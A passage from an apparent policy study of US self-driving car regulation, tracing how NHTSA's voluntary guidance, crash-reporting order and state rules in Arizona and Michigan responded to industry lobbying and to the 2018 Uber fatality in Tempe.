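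DOT's committees have met less often in recent years. They held 186 meetings in 2017. In 2025, the 30 committees that DOT still classed as active held 19 in total, so at least 11 of them did not meet.

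## How did federal voluntary guidance change after companies objected to the 2016 version?

The federal advisory committees produced little that officials used, so NHTSA's guidance is a better place to look for industry influence. The agency published its first full policy on self-driving cars in September 2016 and replaced it a year later, after companies and many others had commented. In the replacement, which was much shorter, NHTSA asked much less of companies. The comments are public and predate the replacement, so readers can compare what each group wanted with what NHTSA changed.

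### The 2016 policy

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) had four parts: guidance for companies, a model policy for states, an explanation of the agency's existing powers, and a discussion of new ones. NHTSA chose guidance over a rule because guidance was quicker. It told companies the guidance was "not mandatory" but said it might make parts binding later.

The guidance centred on a safety assessment letter that each company would send to NHTSA's chief counsel. The letter would cover 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, privacy, ethics, the conditions in which the vehicle could drive, and how the company had tested it. For each area, a company official would sign a statement that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature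 on public roads, and another after any significant update, such as software that allowed the car to drive at night.

The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA's list of next steps included a rule to make it mandatory, so companies had good reason to see the letter as a draft of a future requirement.

NHTSA proposed that each state choose a lead agency, take applications from companies that wanted to test, and issue a permit for every test vehicle. Applicants would have to show that they could pay at least $5 million in damages. NHTSA urged states to let DOT alone regulate how the technology performed, and said it did not intend for states to turn the guidance for companies into law. Yet its model application included a declaration that the company's vehicles followed that guidance, so a state that copied the model would have made the voluntary guidance a condition of testing.

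The last part discussed approval before sale, which would have reversed the American practice of letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In one version, NHTSA would test prototypes and decide whether the vehicle could be sold. In a hybrid version, manufacturers would still certify that they met existing standards, and NHTSA or an outside expert would approve the automated features that no standard covered. Either version would have required Congress to change the law. NHTSA also discussed gaining the power to order immediate action against imminent hazards and granting larger exemptions from the federal standards. Companies would have welcomed the larger exemptions.

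NHTSA said it neither advocated nor opposed any of these powers, and it acknowledged that approval would be difficult. It had no objective measure of safe automated driving, so at first its staff would have had to rely on engineering judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft, had told NHTSA that it dealt with only a few manufacturers and rarely considered an entirely new airliner.

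### What commenters wanted

NHTSA took written comments until November 22, 2016, and held public meetings on November 10 and December 12. It received 1,126 comments, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017). Other accounts give a lower figure of more than 160 "stakeholder" comments, which may leave out letters from private individuals, but that is a guess. Most of the comments described here came after the November 8 election, so the commenters knew that Donald Trump's appointees would write the next version.

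Approval before sale drew the strongest objections. In the R Street Institute's *R Street, CEI and TechFreedom ask NHTSA to revise autonomous vehicle guidance* (2016), Ian Adams accused NHTSA of "embracing" pre-sale approval and so upending five decades of policy. He exaggerated, since NHTSA had only asked for views on it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that approval could delay life-saving technology and make American companies less competitive. Hagemann (2016) argued in *Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*, a comment from the Niskanen Center, that government policy was already the biggest hurdle to deployment.

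David Strickland, who had run NHTSA when it issued its first statement on automated vehicles in 2013, made the fullest argument. By 2016 he was a partner at the law firm Venable and represented a coalition of companies. At the December meeting (NHTSA, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting*, 2016), he said manufacturers in Europe "cram like hell" to get one car approved, after which regulators leave it alone. He also doubted that any test could show a machine would handle everything it might meet on the road. He preferred to look at how a company had developed its software, watch how the fleet performed, and recall vehicles that fell short. He thought the 15-point letter would provide some of the information needed about software development.

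Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who later regretted ACAT's closure, also worried that approvals might take years unless Congress gave NHTSA more staff and money. He favoured asking each developer to publish a safety case explaining what it means by safety and how it will measure and monitor it. Smith also said that a voluntary letter could work as a soft form of approval if states required it and NHTSA looked more favourably on companies that filed one.

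This was also the carmakers' main worry. At the December meeting, Paul Scullion of Global Automakers, whose members included Toyota, Honda and Hyundai, said his association was "generally supportive" of the letter as a concept. He wanted NHTSA to protect companies' secrets and to publish a draft of the letter before settling its form. He feared that states would demand the letter before allowing tests, and he asked NHTSA to remove the contradictory advice to states and declare that regulating tests was a federal responsibility.

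Leigh Merino of the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents parts suppliers, also warned that voluntary guidelines would become requirements in practice. She wanted NHTSA to treat test vehicles differently from vehicles on sale, because engineers often modify test cars in ways that break federal standards.

These fears had some basis. California's motor vehicle department soon proposed to require the letter, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*. Even academics could write about the guidance as if it were binding. For example, *NHTSA's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (Miller, Beales and Pérez, 2016) set out what companies should do "to comply".

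Safety and consumer groups wanted NHTSA to go further. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Comment* (2016) of an "ongoing rush" to win public acceptance. Consumer Reports asked for compulsory reporting and strong federal standards in its *CR-CU comments to NHTSA on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. It argued that states were not equipped to judge whether a self-driving car was safe and that manufacturers' incentives might differ from the public interest. William Wallace of Consumer Reports said at the December meeting that NHTSA should tell states whether it had verified that a vehicle met the guidance. He opposed overriding state authority before strong federal standards were in place.

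Rich (2016), who directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, supported the guidance on privacy and cybersecurity. Rodney Slater, a former transportation secretary, wanted NHTSA to have the power over imminent hazards that he said other branches of the Transportation Department already had. Erika Jones, a former NHTSA chief counsel who was by then a law firm partner, replied that she could not see where the agency's recall powers fell short.

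### The 2017 replacement

Secretary Elaine Chao released *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* on September 12, 2017, at a test site in Michigan. The head of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the president of the National Federation of the Blind appeared beside her. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 27 pages in the new guidance and 112 in the 2016 policy. NHTSA had removed the two parts on its powers, including the discussion of approval before sale.

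NHTSA also cut the guidance's 15 areas to 12 by dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification, though an endnote still described privacy and ethics as important. The new guidance no longer covered Level 2 driver assistance, and NHTSA no longer asked companies to plan how they would share crash data with one another.

NHTSA replaced the letter with a voluntary safety self-assessment, which it encouraged each company to publish for the public. Companies could test without writing one, and the assessments were "not subject to Federal approval".

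In WardsAuto, the automotive lawyer Richard Wilhelm noted that NHTSA now "encouraged" what it had previously "expected". He also noted that under the 2016 policy, a company could report that a system met the guidance, did not meet it, or fell outside it. Under the 2017 version, it could report only that it had considered a safety element or that the element did not apply. A company that had considered cybersecurity but handled it badly could truthfully give the same answer as one that had handled it well.

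NHTSA still offered states a framework for test permits, but told them they might not need any new process. It dropped the declaration that test vehicles followed the federal guidance, and said it "strongly encourages States not to codify" that guidance. It also advised states not to reserve testing for established vehicle manufacturers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute linked this advice to state legislation that a major carmaker had backed to limit competition, so the advice seems to have disadvantaged at least one large company.

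The same institute slightly misread the old policy when it said that NHTSA had urged states to "implement a rule mandating" the letter. Those words come from the list of steps that NHTSA planned to take itself. The institute was partly right, though, because the model application did suggest that companies give states a copy.

| Request | Who made it | What NHTSA did in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject approval before sale | R Street Institute, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Strickland | Removed the discussion |
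| Make clear that the guidance is voluntary | R Street Institute | Granted, with dozens of reminders |
| Discourage states from making the guidance law | Global Automakers, parts suppliers | Granted, though states could ignore the advice |
| Protect companies' secrets in the letter | Global Automakers | Abolished the letter and told companies to leave secrets out of self-assessments |
| Treat test vehicles differently | Parts suppliers | Partly granted: dropped the advice that state applicants declare they meet federal standards, but applied the safety elements to testing as well as sale |
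| Declare testing a federal responsibility | Global Automakers | Refused: kept advice on state test permits |
| Keep guidance on privacy and cybersecurity | Rich | Kept cybersecurity, moved privacy to an endnote |
| Require companies to report safety data | Consumer Reports | Refused |
| Tell states whether a vehicle meets the guidance | Wallace | Refused |
| Seek power over imminent hazards | Slater | Removed the discussion |

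Companies and their allies got far more of what they wanted than the consumer groups did, though not everything. The carmakers' alliance thought the new guidance struck "the right balance", Insurance Journal reported. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety saw "no real guardrails" in it, and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said it let manufacturers do whatever they wanted.

### Federal policy from 2018 to 2026

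Chao's department published two more versions, neither of which brought back the letter. AV 3.0, in 2018, extended the voluntary approach to trucks, public transport and railways, and left the 2017 guidance in force. AV 4.0, which DOT wrote with the White House in 2020, mostly set out principles for the many federal agencies with an interest in the technology.

Under President Biden, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order on crash reporting but left the self-assessments voluntary. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it proposed the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies that chose to join would undergo independent assessments of their safety processes and report regularly to NHTSA, and could use the program to obtain exemptions from federal standards. This would have restored some of the federal review that the 2016 policy had envisioned,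 but a company whose vehicles already met the standards could still have sold them without joining.

The second Trump administration announced its own framework in April 2025. Its stated principles were to prioritise safety, unleash American innovation and enable commercial deployment, and it also aimed to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2025). NHTSA first revised the crash-reporting order and extended an exemption for research and demonstration vehicles, previously limited to imports, to cars built in the United States. Its chief counsel announced the extension in a letter, and the agency granted the first exemption to American-built vehicles that August.

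In September 2025 the administration listed three planned rules for automated vehicles without manual controls. They would amend the standards on transmission controls, windshield defrosting and wiping, and lights. These changes would make it easier to sell a car with no driver's seat, but would not set a minimum standard for how well it drives. NHTSA was also partway through reviewing how 81 federal standards applied to unusual vehicle designs.

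The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 count of finished rules did not include AV STEP. The interim rule on exemptions had come out by July. The national performance standard now in development could eventually set binding requirements for how companies' vehicles drive, which the 2016 guidance could not do.

### Did the objections cause the change?

The evidence is good on the first two questions of the capture test. Companies and their allies asked for specific changes in 2016, and most of the 2017 changes favored them. It is much harder to show that their comments caused those changes.

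Chao said the new policy incorporated concerns that companies and others had raised. A NHTSA official told reporters that "the public spoke and the department listened", and the Competitive Enterprise Institute was pleased that the agency had "largely adopted" its recommendations. These statements are weak evidence that the objections caused the changes, because officials like to appear responsive and lobbying groups like to appear effective.

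The main rival explanation is that Trump's appointees wanted less regulation and would have written much the same text anyway. NHTSA's decision to drop the letter entirely, when Global Automakers had asked for safeguards, supports this. Wilhelm thought the industry "may have gotten more than it asked for", since a manufacturer facing a lawsuit could no longer argue that NHTSA had received its letter and raised no concerns.

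The details fit the companies' objections better than a general wish to deregulate. Scullion had identified the clause that asked test applicants to declare that they followed the guidance, and that clause was later removed. The advice against favouring established carmakers also looks like a response to a specific dispute. An administration that only wanted fewer rules might have cut the whole section on state permits.

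NHTSA had already promised a revision before the election. In its *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016), the agency said it would issue a new version within a year that took account of comments. Nathaniel Beuse, who signed the request, later represented Aurora on TTAC. A Democratic administration might well have clarified the advice to states, but it would have been less likely to abandon the letter, which NHTSA had planned to make mandatory. Either party might have dropped approval before sale, since Biden's officials did not revive it.

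Most likely, the comments shaped many of the details, while the change of administration decided the general direction and what happened to the letter. That would be real influence, but the evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Early drafts or records of private meetings could change this judgment. The published documents are not enough to settle the question because NHTSA did not answer the comments one by one in the new guidance.

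It is also uncertain whether the public was worse off. Dropping approval before sale may have been sensible, since NHTSA had neither the tests nor the staff to do it well. The letter had little immediate value, as NHTSA never published the further details it had promised and the Eno Center for Transportation reported that no manufacturer ever sent one. Losing the planned rule behind the letter was more serious, because it would have required every company to tell the regulator about its safety work before testing on public roads. The carmakers' association had been willing to support a version of that letter.

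## What did voluntary safety reports reveal, and what changed after the 2018 Uber death?

Six months after NHTSA replaced its proposed safety letter with a voluntary self-assessment, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not filed a self-assessment, and no federal or Arizona rule required it to explain its safety plans before testing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. It can recommend changes but not order them, and it does not assign legal blame. Its findings are a useful test of voluntary reporting because they detail what a good safety report should have told the regulator.

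### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before mostly labelling her a bicycle.

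Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored her previous positions. Without that history, it usually treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her own lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing this way.

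The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no alert. After that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

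Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and found its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. Switching off the braking broke no federal safety standard, because none required cars to have it.

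The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's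 insufficient oversight of testing.

The operator comes first in that list, but much of the report's analysis is about Uber. The self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. In autumn 2017 it cut the employees in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had good reason to think that operators were not always watching the road, yet it relied on a single operator as its main protection against a crash.

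Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing with a person on board, so its officials had no safety plan to review. The state suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but other companies could still run such tests without applying when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

The NTSB criticised NHTSA's guidance at length, but it did not list the agency among the contributing factors or find that weak federal guidance caused the death. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, was blunter in a separate statement, writing, "It's time for NHTSA to live up to its stated goals". The investigation showed that neither federal nor state officials had checked Uber's precautions before the company tested its cars on public roads.

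### Few companies filed, and NHTSA did not evaluate the filings

By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California with an operator on board. In 2020, 23 of the 66 companies with California test permits had filed one, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The other 43 had not, even though federal officials were encouraging companies to file. Some permit holders may have been doing little testing.

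The filings also varied in quality. Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, told an industry symposium that some were quite detailed and technical while others were "marketing brochures". NHTSA did not evaluate them, so a company that described its weaknesses honestly got no more credit from the regulator than one that published promotional material. The NTSB found in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that the filings had a "very limited benefit" and that many lacked meaningful safety or technical information.

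Uber filed its first self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash and shortly before it resumed testing. By the time its cars returned to the road, it had put a second person back in each one, left Volvo's emergency braking on, installed cameras that detected inattention in real time, and set up a separate safety department. It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. The death and the investigation seem to have done far more than the guidance to get Uber to disclose safety information.

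Pennsylvania had more success with a voluntary system. Its transportation department introduced test permits a few months after the Tempe crash, and told the NTSB that Uber's conduct there had significantly influenced its guidance. Companies did not need a permit, but all six testing in the state got one. They could submit either their federal self-assessment or a plan written for the state, and officials asked each company for clarification or more documents before approving its submission. This suggests that the federal system's biggest weakness was the lack of any review. Companies will take part in a voluntary scheme if they value official approval, and reviewers can then question them about what they left out.

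### NHTSA declined to require reports

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing, or planning to test, a developmental automated driving system on public roads to submit a self-assessment (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate these reports and decide whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including ways to monitor whether operators were paying attention (H-19-48). Requiring the reports without reviewing them might have produced another promotional document, but a serious review might well have questioned Uber's decision to use one operator.

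In a letter dated March 6, NHTSA (2020) declined to require the reports. James Owens, its acting administrator, wrote that he knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. He called voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. He also asked the NTSB to classify both recommendations as open with an acceptable response.

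Owens had a point about evaluation, since the NTSB acknowledged that it would be hard to develop a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But the NTSB thought reviewers could still judge a company's safeguards as a whole, and Pennsylvania's officials were already reviewing applications without a national standard. His argument is much weaker against H-19-47, because an agency can collect documents before anyone agrees on how to score them. In 2016 NHTSA had itself raised the possibility of making a similar letter mandatory.

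It is also troubling that Owens was waiting for developers in particular to agree. If a regulator will not act until the companies it regulates agree on a test, they can delay regulation by continuing to disagree. The letter does not show that any company asked NHTSA to wait, so it is evidence that the agency depended on industry's knowledge, but not that industry had captured the agency.

Both recommendations still appear to be open. The NTSB's list marks several others as closed, including the one to Uber (closed in April 2024), but not these two. The board pressed the point again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), asking for a requirement that safety-critical information about developmental systems be available and evaluated.

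NHTSA may now be closer to having the tests it lacked in 2020. A planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would seek comments on objective, repeatable ways to assess automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on new requirements for how the vehicles drive. A driving test would not necessarily cover Uber's main failings, which concerned how the company supervised people while its software was unfinished.

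### How the Standing General Order works

In 2021, NHTSA required companies to report crashes, but not their safety plans. It did this through the Standing General Order, which it issued under an existing legal power to demand reports and answers from companies. The quarterly reports it already received from manufacturers did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and included deaths and injuries only when someone had alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written in 2026 to justify extending the order, explains how the order works.

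The order currently applies to 106 companies that NHTSA has named. They include makers of vehicles and equipment with automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, and companies that operate automated fleets. Private owners and drivers do not have to report anything.

A company must report a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States, the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the crash was serious enough. The 30-second window covers cases where the system switched off, or the driver took over, just before impact. A report therefore does not prove that the system was at fault, or even that it was still driving at impact.

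The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. NHTSA has changed the deadlines and thresholds twice since 2021:

| Type of crash | 2021 order | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
| Air bag deployed | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
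| Vehicle towed, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report unless another condition applies |
| Less serious crash, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a higher threshold |
| Less serious crash, Level 2 | No report | No report | No report |

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information from the public. On the reporting form, this has included the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all of this and can investigate, but outsiders may learn little beyond the date, the place and the damage. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises this problem in its account of three deaths where companies' filings listed one of Tesla's driver-assistance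 systems as engaged. TTAC had asked NHTSA to review such redactions.

### Which of industry's objections were sound?

Companies had a good case against the one-day deadline. Commenters told NHTSA that it was burdensome, brought no real benefit, and made inaccurate reports more likely. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA conceded that it often did not follow up for several days. It also said that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly notable crash anyway. Relying on this is a little risky, because a company with something to hide has the least reason to call. Still, a five-day limit is short enough for most investigations to begin while the evidence is available.

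They were also right about duplicate reports. A car's manufacturer, software developer and fleet operator could all be required to report the same crash, and NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes confused its staff. A monthly form confirming that a company had nothing to report was also of little use.

The general complaint about cost is less persuasive, because the sums are small for companies developing self-driving cars. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs them about $2.4 million in staff time. That averages about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies expected to report, although a company with many cars on the road will pay far more than one with a small test fleet. At the same wages, the earlier version would have cost about $4 million.

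The objection about missing mileage, which TTAC shared, is sound, but it is a reason to collect more data. Crash counts are also hard to compare because companies learn of crashes in different ways. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report many more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, even if their cars are equally safe.

Companies are therefore right to object when people rank them by the number of reports. But NHTSA uses the order mainly to find individual crashes and patterns that may point to a defect, which doesn't require mileage data. In the Tempe crash, an investigator could see that the software had discarded its record of where a pedestrian had been without knowing how far Uber's fleet had driven.

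### What the 2025 amendments changed

NHTSA had already made the order easier on companies under President Biden. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe that year's amendment as a response to industry concerns. The amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and clarified when the reporting period begins.

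The Trump administration went further in April 2025, when an NHTSA amendment ended the one-day deadline, duplicate reports and empty monthly forms. It also cut the number of questions and required updates only when certain details changed, such as the severity of an injury or the account of what happened. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, described the amendment as an attempt to streamline reporting and focus on critical safety information. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quoted Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, as saying that the administration's first changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process".

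NHTSA also stopped requiring some crash reports. If a car using Level 2 driver assistance is towed after a crash, its manufacturer now has to report the crash only if an air bag deployed, someone died or went to hospital, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. A crash that wrecks a car can therefore go unreported. NHTSA kept the towing condition for automated driving systems because they have more control over the vehicle.

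For less serious crashes involving automated driving, companies now report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. This mostly removes minor collisions in which someone else hit a robotaxi. Many of these will be the other driver's fault, but a series of them could be a sign that robotaxis brake unexpectedly. The rules also now cover crashes in which a vulnerable road user is struck, rather than all crashes that "involve" one, which may exclude a cyclist who falls while swerving to avoid a car.

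It is harder to say who was behind these changes. According to The Verge Today, Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump's transition team was considering abolishing the order, which would have favoured Tesla. Tesla sells driver assistance on a very large scale, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been a major backer of Trump's campaign. NHTSA kept the order but dropped the towing condition for Level 2. That probably helped Tesla, but it also helped every other manufacturer of such systems, and NHTSA's explanation does not show that Tesla asked for the change.

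The evidence of industry influence is stronger here than in the 2017 guidance, because NHTSA names public comments as one reason for the longer deadline. It still doesn't show capture, because the agency also gave reasons from its own experience, and a regulator concerned only with safety could have made at least the deadline change. The public may have lost something from the narrower towing rule, but nobody can measure how much without the missing reports.

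### The order's uncertain future

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced a proposal to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. It is unclear what became of that plan. In March 2026 NHTSA sought to extend the existing requirements for three years and received 14 comments from companies, safety and consumer groups, state officials and individuals. Most expressly supported the extension. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), for example, called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work.

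Many commenters also wanted changes, including to the definition of a crash, the list of companies covered and the publication of data. NHTSA made none of them. It decided that the order was already balanced and that most of the proposals would change it too much for an extension. Industry had won most of its important arguments the year before, so keeping the order unchanged favored companies over anyone who wanted mileage data or fewer redactions.

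NHTSA now expects around 9,100 initial crash reports a year, about 3,700 of them involving Level 2 systems, which it considers a high estimate. The voluntary system had produced a few dozen documents at most by 2020. In March 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance, the NTSB said that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during a crash. As a result, manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with the mandatory reporting order. In 2017, a year before the crash in Tempe, the NTSB had asked federal agencies to require such recording.

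## How did states write their own rules, and how close were companies to the drafting?

Because no federal rule required a safety plan before testing, each state had to decide whether to ask for one. By June 2019, the NTSB counted 29 states with some kind of policy on automated driving and 21 with no rules on testing. Arizona, Michigan and California all wanted to attract the industry but made their rules differently. Arizona's governor issued an executive order, Michigan's legislature passed bills that carmakers had developed, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote regulations after publishing drafts for comment.

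### Arizona's order and its oversight committee

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey signed his order on August 25, 2015. It let companies test on public roads without applying for permission or reporting anything about their tests. Someone had to be able to direct the vehicle if necessary, but that person did not have to be in it. That day, Ducey was in Tucson to promote a new research partnership between Uber and the University of Arizona.

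The order created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, and no company, city or safety group had a seat on it. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* page lists nine members: a chair from the governor's office and two people each from the state's transportation, public safety and insurance departments and the University of Arizona. It is unclear whether the two university members had anything to do with the Uber partnership.

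The committee first met almost a year after the order. According to the Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee's *Minutes* (2016), the meeting lasted 42 minutes. Members watched a presentation called "Autonomous Vehicles 101" and heard from four members of the public, including one who was worried about hacking and one who offered a briefing on Google. The committee agreed to meet again in October and perhaps visit a Google site. ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018) reported that the committee did meet in October but nobody took minutes, and that it had not formally met since. (Another local station, 12 News, counted only the first meeting.) The governor's office replied that the committee had fulfilled its purpose by reviewing the order and then the federal guidance.

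IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes one member's explanation to NTSB investigators. The member said the committee had decided that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", and that no more action was needed if companies obeyed the order and existing law. But neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies, so members had little basis for that judgment.

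The committee had no industry members, yet it reached the conclusion that most companies would have wanted. Its remit may explain why. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) describes a committee meant to work with companies to create "the most supportive environment possible" while also promoting public safety.

### The emails between Uber and the governor's office

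Shortly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, The Guardian published emails between Ducey's staff and Uber, obtained through public records requests. Staff had set up meetings for Uber, helped its executives approach Phoenix officials about lifting an airport ban, and had the governor's office tweet a message the company suggested about Uber Eats, according to VOA News' *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber*. Uber invited one senior aide to work from its San Francisco offices, though the aide never did.

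In August 2016, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that tests with safety drivers would begin that weekend, and asked for the name of "someone discreet in Phoenix PD" Uber could notify. The Guardian presented this as secret testing, which Ducey's spokesman called "100 percent false". 12 News, which had requested the emails itself, also found the claim of secrecy hard to defend. The governor's order was public, and Waymo had been testing in Arizona since April 2016.

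However, the public did not know how well the cars drove, and Arizona had never asked Uber or Waymo how often their human operators had to intervene. After the crash, 12 News cited New York Times reporting that Uber's cars were failing to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo's averaged 5,600 miles.

The emails show that Uber had easy access to the governor's staff and received favours from them. They are weaker evidence about the order, because the message about testing came a year after it. Ducey had helped Uber before he took up self-driving cars. He told a state agency to stop citing Uber's drivers under taxi law, and he backed a ride-hailing law like one his predecessor had vetoed. Uber may have persuaded him, or he may already have agreed with the company. An Arizona representative told the Senate of Canada that the state's first principle for automated vehicles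 was "getting rid of burdensome regulations", which suggests that Ducey's administration would have welcomed testing by any company that asked.

In March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, Arizona began requiring companies testing with nobody in the car to state in writing that their vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and were registered and insured. Companies had up to 60 days after testing began to send the statement, and the transportation department had no process for checking it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a safety plan and have experts review it. In 2021, the legislature put much of the 2018 order into law, according to the timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

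### Michigan's carmakers drafted the bills

The evidence of company drafting is much better in Michigan. Kirk Steudle, the state's transportation director, said that General Motors and other carmakers had developed the legislation and presented it to his department and to Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced it (Korosec, 2016, *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country*). Governor Rick Snyder signed the four bills in December 2016.

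The most disputed bill dealt with SAVE projects, in which a company offers the public rides in a fleet of self-driving cars. Only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could run one. The version that first passed the Senate defined this as a company that had already distributed vehicles in the United States. A manufacturer could start a project once it had certified its own eligibility, chosen the area, and notified the state. The Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) noted that the manufacturer would not need the state's approval.

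In return, manufacturers agreed to insure every car, accept liability when the automated system was at fault, and send periodic summaries of incidents to the state and NHTSA. Arizona asked for no such summaries, so the carmakers' bill was stricter than Arizona's order in at least this respect.

In September 2016, Google's John Krafcik objected in a letter to a House committee that the definitions in Michigan's driverless car bills could exclude companies like his, according to Auto Service World's *Google Seeks Amendment To Michigan Driverless Car Bills*. A week after the letter became public, the committee's records listed Google as a supporter. Four months after writing the letter, Krafcik called for a national voluntary framework at ACAT.

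Legislators had added a second way to qualify. Under the final text, summarised in the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), a company also counted as a manufacturer if it had:

- built automated vehicles in the United States that met federal standards,
- driven at least one million miles on public roads with the system on and a test driver aboard, and
- obtained at least $10 million in insurance or an equivalent.

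Google's cars had driven more than the million miles needed, but a new company might take years to reach that total. The amendment therefore helped the most advanced technology company much more than it helped start-ups. A company could also work with an established carmaker that supplied or controlled the cars. Uber said that the amendments resolved many of its problems but still complained of "anti-tech protectionist elements". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith found the final wording so unclear that he could not say what it did.

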